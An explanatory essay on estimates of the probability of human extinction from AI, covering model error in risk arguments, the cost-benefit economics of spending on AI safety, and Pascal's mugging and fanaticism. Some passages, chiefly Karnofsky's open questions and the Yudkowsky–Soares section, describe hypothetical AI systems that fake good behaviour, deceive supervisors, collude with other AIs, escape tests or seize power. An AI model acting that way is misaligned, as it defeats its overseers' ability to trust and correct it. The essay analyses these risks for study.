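The drop from 99.9% to 96.4% multiplies humanity's chance of survival by 36, from 0.1% to 3.6%. Someone whose argument gave a 10% chance of extinction would only move to 11% with the same assumptions about flaws. Model error therefore matters most for extreme estimates.

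To estimate how often careful arguments are wrong, Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical papers. It suggests that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that the top ones do. This is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

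Checking the arithmetic won't reveal a mistake in the theory or in how it was applied. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had applied a good theory too narrowly, leaving a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory lacked radioactive heating, which no physicist yet knew about.

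### The collider that might have destroyed the Earth

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people worried that it might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and have not destroyed the stars. An influential analysis using this argument put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

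That analysis had about thirty steps. If each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, over a million times the risk it reported. The analysis did have a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare.

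However, correcting for the effect didn't raise the estimate. Tegmark and Bostrom did so and got a risk below one in a trillion per year. A flaw in an argument for safety doesn't show that the danger is real. The overall risk therefore depends heavily on P(*X* | not *A*), which is the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

Ord and colleagues admit this when they discuss a second machine, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from it, and the safety argument had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist could fairly answer that most ways for a safety argument to fail don't involve a black hole destroying the Earth, so the chance might be lower than 0.15%.

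The best part of the Geneva safety case was that it offered three arguments. Physicists first argued that tiny black holes would evaporate. They then argued that any stable ones would probably be electrically charged, so their effects on other bodies would already have revealed them. Finally, they argued that even if this was wrong, dangerous black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Having several arguments helps only if they don't share an assumption that would undermine them all if it were false.

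One of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, later spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human calculation is reliable enough to justify so low an overall estimate of the risk. The figure can only be the risk assuming the physics is right.

### Yann LeCun's 0.01%

TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reports that LeCun puts p(doom) below 0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping humanity out. These are different claims, because the chance of such an impact is about one in a million per century, a hundred times lower than 0.01%. Scribner quotes LeCun making a milder comparison. He calls any estimate a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who gave nuclear war a 4% chance could agree and still put the chance of doom from AI at 0.4%.

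LeCun's reasons are clearer than his estimate. In Time's *Yann LeCun*, he proposes building AI systems around hard-wired objectives so that they can't produce output that violates their guardrails. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects human-level AI perhaps within five to ten years, from new designs rather than today's language models, and thinks these designs can be safe by construction. He compares the problem to jet engines, which nobody could have made safe in 1930 because they hadn't been invented. TechSpot quotes his fallback: "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it."

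The total stays below 0.01% only if the chance that this argument is flawed, multiplied by the risk if it is, is below 0.01%. If the risk given a flaw is 5%, the median answer among AI researchers in 2023, LeCun can allow only a 0.2% chance that he is wrong. That is hard to reconcile with his Time interview, where he described safety as a complicated engineering problem "that we haven't even begun to solve". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also disagree with him, which he attributes to their inability to imagine how to make such systems safe. He may be right about the engineering, but a 0.2% chance of being wrong is far too low for a design that nobody has built.

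LeCun's fallback is a separate argument, and it helps somewhat. Developers who see that a system is dangerous may well refuse to build it, but every one of them would have to notice the danger in time and refuse. The comparison with aircraft also assumes that people will recognize danger before it is too late. Time's editors noted that aviation became safe by trial and error, and that thousands of passengers died in the process. A first fatal error with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it, although LeCun could reply that weaker systems will have smaller accidents first.

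### Roman Yampolskiy's nines

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives the opposite answer. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares controlling superintelligence for the next hundred years to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Business Insider reports that he thinks survival depends on writing extremely complex software with no bugs for a century, though no AI model so far has been completely safe.

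The argument is stronger than it may sound, because risks accumulate. A constant risk of 6.7% a year reaches 99.9% in a century, and 6.7% wouldn't be a wild assumption if people kept running superintelligent systems they couldn't control. But the risks in different years aren't independent. If such systems turn out to be easy to live with, the risk is low in all hundred years. Anyone who gives that possibility a 5% chance can't put the total risk much above 95%.

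The perpetual motion analogy is also too strong. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break laws they have tested for well over a century, and nobody has a comparable law about controlling AI. Even a proof that no one can guarantee a system's safety forever wouldn't show that the system will kill everyone, since most software bugs aren't fatal.

When the host of Info-Tech Research Group's *Roman Yampolskiy* asked whether 99.99% had enough nines, Yampolskiy told him to "keep adding nines". He said he keeps meeting people who have independent reasons to expect doom, and that each of them logically adds another nine. But a new route to extinction adds a nine only if it has a 90% chance of killing everyone by itself, because each extra nine cuts the chance of survival to a tenth. A route with a 20% chance would only raise 99.99% to 99.992%, and it would take about ten such routes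 to add a nine.

The host then asked Yampolskiy why he didn't say 100%. He answered that his argument might contain a mistake. That is the right reason, but it doesn't fit the figure. Assuming humanity would have a 70% chance of surviving if he is mistaken, 99.9% allows at most a 0.14% chance that he is. The highest estimate attributed to him, 99.999999%, allows at most about one in 70 million, which is thousands of times lower than the rate at which medical journals retract papers. Both estimates must also leave room for the chance that people decide not to build superintelligence, which he thinks is small.

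### Holden Karnofsky's middle range

In 2022, when he ran Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky rejected both extremes and considered any odds of an AI takeover between 10% and 90% reasonable. That range applies to a hypothetical situation in which a leading company is within a year of building transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and has between six months and two years to make it safe. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, and discusses his work there in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

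He reached this view by listing the questions that were still open. Training might produce systems that do what people intend, or systems that behave well only because trainers reward them for it and that would seize power if they could do so safely. Abilities might grow slowly enough for people to use each generation of AI to check the next, or jump so far ahead that no human supervisor could tell whether a system was deceiving them. He also didn't know how careful the companies would be, or whether AI systems set to watch one another would report problems or collude.

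Suppose the risk of takeover is 2% if these questions have favourable answers and 95% if they don't. Someone whose overall estimate is below 10% then has to give unfavourable answers less than a 9% chance, and someone whose estimate is above 90% has to give them about a 95% chance. Karnofsky thinks nobody knows enough to be that sure, and he is probably right about his scenario.

The range doesn't apply to every p(doom), however, because it concerns takeover, which people might survive, and assumes that transformative AI arrives very soon. Someone who accepted the range but gave such an early arrival a 10% chance could put the takeover risk from that scenario anywhere between 1% and 9%. The range also doesn't follow from the model-error formula, which raised a risk of one in a million to 0.1%, not 10%.

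### Extreme probabilities that people have earned

Ord and colleagues argue that people can sometimes be very confident, even though any argument may be flawed. They mention Yudkowsky's point that lotteries couldn't operate if people were unable to work out probabilities below one in a million. The chance of picking the right six numbers out of 49 is about one in 14 million. The draw might be rigged, but someone holding a ticket has no reason to think the cheats chose the numbers on it, so the risk of error doesn't change the estimate.

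The formula therefore raises a tiny probability only when there is some reason to expect the event if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues discuss the objection that dropping a pencil might destroy the world, since nobody can prove that it won't. There is no known mechanism by which it could, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the worries cancel out.

It also can't be right to give 1% to every claim that someone might make. If 365 people each name a different day next year on which AI will kill everyone, giving each of them 1% adds up to 365%. A detailed prophecy has to share its probability with all its rivals. The claim that AI causes extinction somehow, at some time, is much broader, and people who know the technology have described several mechanisms for it. It deserves more than a pencil does, though that alone doesn't settle whether the right number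 is 0.1% or 10%. (Whether a person may ignore a probability once it is small enough is a question about choice, not belief.)

Ord and colleagues also applied their argument to itself. In their main example, a safety report gives a risk of one in a billion, and their method raises it to one in a million. If a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that their argument is wrong and the report should be taken at face value, the reader should still put the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

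### The case for being confident about superintelligence

Yudkowsky warns against certainty but is himself listed at over 95%. He and Nate Soares defend their confidence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where their prediction is conditional on someone building AI far more capable than people. They argue that present methods grow AI systems instead of designing them, so a system ends up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training. In their view, the world that best satisfied those drives would contain nothing humans value, and a system that capable would bring it about.

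A person can be confident about an outcome without knowing how it will happen. An amateur who plays a top chess program can't predict its moves but can be nearly sure of losing. Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity would be in the amateur's position, and that people would survive an AI with unfamiliar goals only by an unlikely coincidence. On this view, uncertainty about the AI's goals makes things worse, because many more possible goals exclude people than include them.

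Their confidence is conditional on somebody building superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Governments could make that less likely, so the argument is a reason not to build such a system. It doesn't support the idea that everyone is doomed whatever anyone does.

Even as a conditional estimate, though, the 95% could be wrong because of model error. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* disputes one of the assumptions behind it, that people would have to solve alignment by themselves. Developers could first build AI that is roughly as capable as humans and have it work on alignment. In the essay's example, 10,000 copies of the best and most trustworthy researchers, each running at ten times human speed, would do 100,000 researcher-years of work every year. The copies would still have to solve a harder problem than aligning human-level AI, and people would have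 to be able to trust them.

Suppose someone finds Yudkowsky and Soares convincing but gives this reply a 20% chance of being right, with a 10% risk if it is. Their estimate falls to

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%.

One decent objection lowered the estimate from 95% to 78%, so 95% is hard to defend when there are several. Yudkowsky and Soares could be much less confident and still keep their recommendation, since almost nobody would build a machine that had a 78% chance of killing everyone.

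### Complacency, fatalism and closed minds

Rounding a low estimate to zero can make people complacent. A company that thinks the risk is exactly zero has no reason to pay for safety tests, but even a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. LeCun's own plan, which is not to build a system once people realise that it is dangerous, requires someone to test for danger.

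Rounding a probability up to 100% leads to fatalism. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun calls extinction fears "extremely destructive" as well as wrong. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that a small proportion of high school students are depressed partly because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. He gives no figures, and the harm caused by a belief is not evidence that it is false. But if some of these students read "over 10%" or even "95% if anyone builds it" as "we are all going to die", they are distressed by a claim that the source never made.

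Even Yampolskiy isn't a fatalist. He said he hopes the people running the labs will hold back out of self-interest, although the Info-Tech host had introduced him as believing that nothing can stop AI from killing everyone. The Singju Post (2026) describes him as urging a turn to narrow AI, built for single tasks, in an interview where he argued that humanity had already lost the battle for control over superintelligence. That advice makes sense only if humanity still has some chance of survival. A campaign that doubled that chance would save eight million lives in expectation if the probability of extinction were 99.9%, but none if it were 100%.

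The hardest error to notice is that people stop looking for evidence. Suppose two people see an AI system do something that is a hundred times more likely if AI is going to cause extinction than if it is not. The first had accepted an argument that the probability of extinction is one in a million, and now raises it to one in ten thousand. The second had started at 0.1%, only because they allowed for a flaw in the same argument, and now rises to about 9%. The second has to reconsider what they are doing, while the first can reasonably carry on as before.

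People who are very confident can interpret any result as support for their view. Someone sure that AI will cause human extinction may think a well-behaved system is hiding its intentions, and someone sure that it won't may treat each escape from a test environment as an ordinary bug. Either interpretation may be correct in a particular case, but a person who would reach the same conclusion whatever the system did learns nothing from its behaviour.

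For dangerous experiments, Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while a second tries to show that the danger is real, and that the teams take turns criticising each other. They also recommend that other people independently repeat the calculations and that forecasters check their methods against smaller, more common disasters. At Brookhaven, nobody found the gap in the safety argument until the collider had been running for five years.

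## Why does a small chance of extinction weigh so much in expected-value reasoning?

Even a 0.1% risk of extinction amounts to about eight million expected deaths. Timothy Gowers used the same arithmetic to argue that mathematicians' work on AI safety could be worthwhile, even if an international treaty would do far more. He wrote that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. He meant 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. A relative cut of 0.1%, from 10% to 9.99%, would save only a tenth as many.

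That sum includes only people alive today. A second argument compares AI with dangers that governments already refuse to tolerate, and a third includes everyone who might live in the future. A person can reject the third argument and still accept the first two.

### What people pay to avoid a small risk of death

Governments need a way to compare safety with money when they decide, for example, whether to pay for a crash barrier. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that save one of their lives on average. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year, they value one statistical life at $10 million, though this doesn't mean any of them would agree to die for that amount.

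Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or observe how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

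At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of that output.

The $100,000 figure applies the method to a much larger risk than the ones researchers mostly study, which are around 1 in 10,000. A person who would pay $1,000 to remove a risk of that size may not have $100,000 to remove one a hundred times larger. The figure is also the value of removing the entire 1% risk, which no known measure would do.

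### How much to spend on AI risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model to find out how much a society should spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes a typical person who gives up part of their income for ten years to lower a one-off risk of extinction at the end. The person cares only about their own remaining life. If they spend *x*, the risk is

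δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share that money can remove, and α measures how well the spending works. Jones starts with a 1% risk, half of it removable, and assumes that spending an entire year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of the removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

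| Change to the starting assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% without spending | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% without spending | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
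| The person also values one future generation | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend is lower when spending reduces risk very effectively, because society needs less of it, and also when spending reduces risk ineffectively. If spending a year's GDP eliminated only a tenth of the removable risk, the best choice would be to spend nothing.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effect of spending and the other inputs. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the simulations. Recommended spending was at least 1% in about two-thirds of them and zero in a third, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports that 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and that Jones thinks the right amount is far higher than current spending.

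However, these shares look too high even by Jones's own value of life. At the $56,000 of yearly consumption he uses, giving up 15.8% for ten years costs each person about $88,000. In return, their risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. This seems to be because the model measures the rest of a person's life in years of consumption but counts ten years of sacrifice as one. If all ten years count, the best level of spending under the same equation is zero at a 1% risk, rises above zero at about 2.4%, and reaches 15.8% of GDP only at a 10% risk.

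AI safety can still be a good investment after that correction, but the case now depends on a higher risk, or on money working better than Jones assumes. His starting assumption is rather pessimistic, since few people who work on AI safety think it would take a year of the country's entire output to halve the part of the risk that money can remove.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions a different assumption in work like Jones's, that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, and examines whether it might have reasons to help them instead. A reader who finds that plausible can put a lower δ₀ into Jones's model.

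### A large risk doesn't make a measure effective

Spending saves lives only if it lowers the risk. Shulman and Thornley think the US government could fund a set of risk-reducing measures for less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go to pandemic measures, and perhaps $10 billion to AI safety and governance. They expect the whole set to cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people.

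On that assumption, the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At the lowest official value of $7 million per life, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Economists give less weight to later benefits, and discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the total to $646 billion. The measures therefore pass the test, even though the calculation excludes lives saved in other countries. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the measures would pass even without counting the benefit to future generations.

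The weak point is the estimate that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That claim is a judgement, much like a p(doom). If the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, the measures would cost more than they are worth on the same cautious assumptions. Under Jones's starting assumptions, $400 billion would cut the risk from AI by less than 0.005 points, so the two estimates of what the money would achieve differ about twentyfold. Part of the gap arises because Shulman and Thornley also include pandemics and nuclear war.

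Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. In the main scenario, customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received while AI rises to the level of top experts, and a 25% risk of permanently losing control of AI would fall to 14%. That would be a very good trade, but the model assumes that safety research produces knowledge that lowers the risk, so it can't test whether this is true. Gan describes the numbers as the result of judgements about risk, not as estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

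A measure can also backfire. Safety research sometimes makes AI systems more capable, and a rule that slows careful companies may help careless ones. A calculation that multiplies eight billion lives by a small reduction in risk should therefore include the chance that the measure raises the risk. If a policy has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, it saves 1.6 million lives in expectation, compared with eight million if it were certain to lower the risk.

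### Risks that governments refuse to accept

The aviation limit for each kind of catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a plane that stayed in the air for ten years would have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of any given kind of failure. Even if it could fail in a hundred ways, the total chance would be under 1%. Evan Hubinger's estimate for AI over the same period is more than 10%, and everyone is exposed to that risk.

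Nuclear power gives a similar result. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for a reactor is no more than one accident with serious core damage in 10,000 years of operation. If the risk is constant from year to year, Hubinger's minimum is about 1% a year, a hundred times higher. Most accidents with core damage would kill few people or none, and the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 didn't kill anyone directly.

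Comparisons like these show that governments treat similar risks very differently, but not which treatment is wrong. Regulators may have made reactors too expensive. They also set limits that engineers can meet at a tolerable cost, and accept much larger risks elsewhere. About 41,000 people die on American roads each year, which is a risk of about 0.12% per person over ten years, because people value driving. If AI brings large benefits, people might reasonably accept more risk from it than from a power station. (Jones has separately studied how much risk faster growth could justify.)

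Nobody can test Hubinger's 10% estimate the way engineers test a failure rate, so a regulator couldn't apply an aviation safety limit to it directly. The comparison with aviation is more useful as an argument about who has to provide the evidence. An aircraft manufacturer must show that a new plane is safe enough before passengers board it, even if nobody can give an exact probability that it is dangerous.

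Jones also points to the pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People could also see others dying of COVID, and staying at home protected them directly. So while their behaviour is good evidence that people will give up a lot when a danger is visible, it is only weak evidence that they would do so for AI.

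### Counting people who might live later

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he thought most people believe the opposite.

With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the 100% war would kill only 80 million more. But the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and Parfit expected the Earth to remain habitable for at least another billion years, so the last 80 million deaths would also prevent nearly all of the history that humanity could have had.

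Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, puts numbers on that loss. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, the total is

10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ lives,

or ten thousand trillion. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would save 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as saving a million people for certain.

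Bostrom's larger estimate is that the future could hold at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, assuming that people spread through space and that most future minds run on computers. Even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, he calculates that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion, because either number is far larger than any benefit to people now alive.

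Bostrom concludes that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should usually try to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He presents this as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims too.

### Do people who are never born lose anything?

Bostrom assumes that a life has the same value whether or not the person already exists. Person-affecting views deny this. On the strictest of them, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and a person who is never born has lost nothing. The difference between Parfit's two wars is then 80 million deaths and the ruin of the survivors' hopes, which is terrible but much smaller than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99% of people.

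These views have problems. Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to live in constant agony, so they do give weight to someone who doesn't exist yet. Parfit pointed out that large policies also affect who is born. If a government ruins the soil, people will move, meet different partners and have different children. The people who later go hungry wouldn't have existed under a better policy, so it is hard to say that the bad policy made them worse off. Many people respond by giving future lives some weight, but less than present lives.

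Shulman and Thornley object to a different consequence of the argument. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, governments should demand almost any sacrifice from people alive today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Governments might have to cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Voters would reject this, so Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they expect to reduce the risk by almost as much.

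### When a high risk makes the future worth less

Someone who fully accepts the value of future lives can still doubt that preventing extinction has astronomical value. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model in which every century of human life is worth *v* and humanity has the same probability *r* of going extinct in each century. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

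*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries. If it is 20%, the future is worth only four.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks alone. The probability of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it gives humanity this century's *v* and everything afterwards, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. The value of the cut is therefore

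*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Halving a higher risk is more likely to prevent extinction this century, but humanity can expect a shorter future if it survives.

The argument for reducing extinction risk looks even weaker for pessimists if people can lower the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. A cut of one percentage point is worth half a century of human survival when the risk is 2% per century, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives requires humanity to last for ten million centuries, and a civilisation with a 20% risk in every century has practically no chance of lasting that long.

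Thorstad also considers more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the square of time, cutting this century's 20% risk by 10% is worth 4.5 times the present century. If every century has the same value but the 10% cut applies to all future centuries, it is worth only five-ninths of the present century.

These results don't affect the argument about present people. A tenth of the value of a century is still an enormous benefit, and a government can justify paying for it to protect its own citizens' lives. But the claim that preventing extinction matters astronomically more than fighting poverty requires a further assumption.

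### If the danger passes

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Humanity may be in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, when people have powerful technology but haven't learned to control it. If they survive this period, the risk may fall to a low level and stay there. Few people who worry about AI expect a constant risk.

Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries with risk *r* in each, and let *S* be the expected value of the future once it is over. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

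*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1)*S*.

The first part is always less than *v*, but the second can be very large because it includes the long, safe future that people might reach. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
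|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, but neither he nor his followers explain how greater wisdom would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. Colonies on other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a superintelligence that had already taken control of the Earth.

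Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that societies should spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In his model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while most pessimists fear technology. New safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. And each country would rather leave the cost of protecting the world to others.

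Thorstad sets aside the possibility that matters most for AI, which is that a superintelligence under human control might shorten the dangerous period by managing all the other dangers. That would require a lasting solution to the control problem. If people had to solve it again for every new generation of AI, the risk might stay high for centuries.

Even a small chance that the danger will pass can dominate the expected value of reducing extinction risk. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to one in a million per century. In that case, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth about 16,000 centuries, which adds 160 centuries to the expected value. If they otherwise expect the risk to stay at 20% per century, the other 99% adds only a tenth of a century. Nearly all the value then comes from a possibility they think is almost certainly false.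 This brings the argument close to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger can win any argument by promising a large enough reward.

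## Can a probability be too small to count?

In Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger persuades a man to hand over his money by promising him an enormous reward. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the expected value of his offer is the small chance that he isn't, multiplied by the size of the reward, and he can promise as large a reward as he likes. People sometimes suspect the same trick when they hear that a small risk of extinction should outweigh almost everything else. Whether they are right depends on how small the probability is and on whose decision it applies to.

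### Two muggings

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

The number is huge but takes only a few symbols to write. Yudkowsky was thinking of Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its starting probability. Another arrow adds only a few bits to the program, so the threat becomes slightly less likely while the number of victims grows enormously. He worried that an AI that calculated this way would base all its decisions on tiny differences between such probabilities. He said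 he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no solution.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into a promise. His mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers Pascal a deal. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will use them to keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal's expected gain is

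10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days,

so he hands over the wallet. A person can escape Yudkowsky's mugger by ignoring all blackmail, as *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* notes, but that policy doesn't help against someone offering a trade.

Pascal's arithmetic is correct, and by Cromwell's rule he is right not to set the probability to zero. The absurd result comes from multiplying a value that can grow without limit by a probability that stays the same however much the mugger promises. When the mugger offered money, Pascal had been more careful, giving him a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing back 100 livres and a much lower chance of bringing back 20,000. Baumann (2009) remarks in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger didn't object to this. But Pascal then gave a single probability for every magical promise, and the mugger chose the amount afterwards.

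### What fanaticism means

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* large enough that getting *V* with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting *v* for certain.

Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on value has to accept this, because any *V* greater than *v*/ε is large enough. If *v* is a million lives and ε is one in a trillion, *V* must exceed 10¹⁸ lives. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also states a version for bad outcomes, which fits extinction better: for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

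The definition of fanaticism covers every probability, however small. Someone who would give up a guaranteed good for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a much greater good isn't necessarily a fanatic, since they might refuse if the chance were one in a trillion.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that rejecting fanaticism, though it sounds easy, has consequences that are hard to accept. In the paper's example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

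| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | 1% |
| 9,206 | 10⁹²⁰⁶ | just under 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade seems worth making, but a person who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. If each ticket is better than the one before, and anything better than a better ticket is also better than the original, the last ticket must be better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it accepts this conclusion, a term that means nearly the same as "fanatical".

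Someone who wants to avoid that conclusion has to reject one of the two assumptions. They can say that at least one trade is bad because no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for the slightly lower probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. Or they can say that every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is still worse than the first, which makes their preferences intransitive. They might then pay for each trade and pay again to get the original ticket back. The argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, so every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has to be reckless, timid or intransitive.

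Recklessness also causes problems in cases other than the deathbed one. The St Petersburg gamble gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and the gamble is better than any prize it can give. A reckless person who had played once would always swap the prize for another play, even though the two gambles were equally good before either was played.

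A reckless person will also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas describe a case in which our descendants could build a utopia but instead devote nearly all their resources to searching for infinite value, even as they grow more certain that it doesn't exist.

### Why Wilkinson accepts fanaticism

Wilkinson asks readers to choose between two uses for $2,000. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other pays for research that has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He thinks the research is better because the alternatives to fanaticism are even harder to believe.

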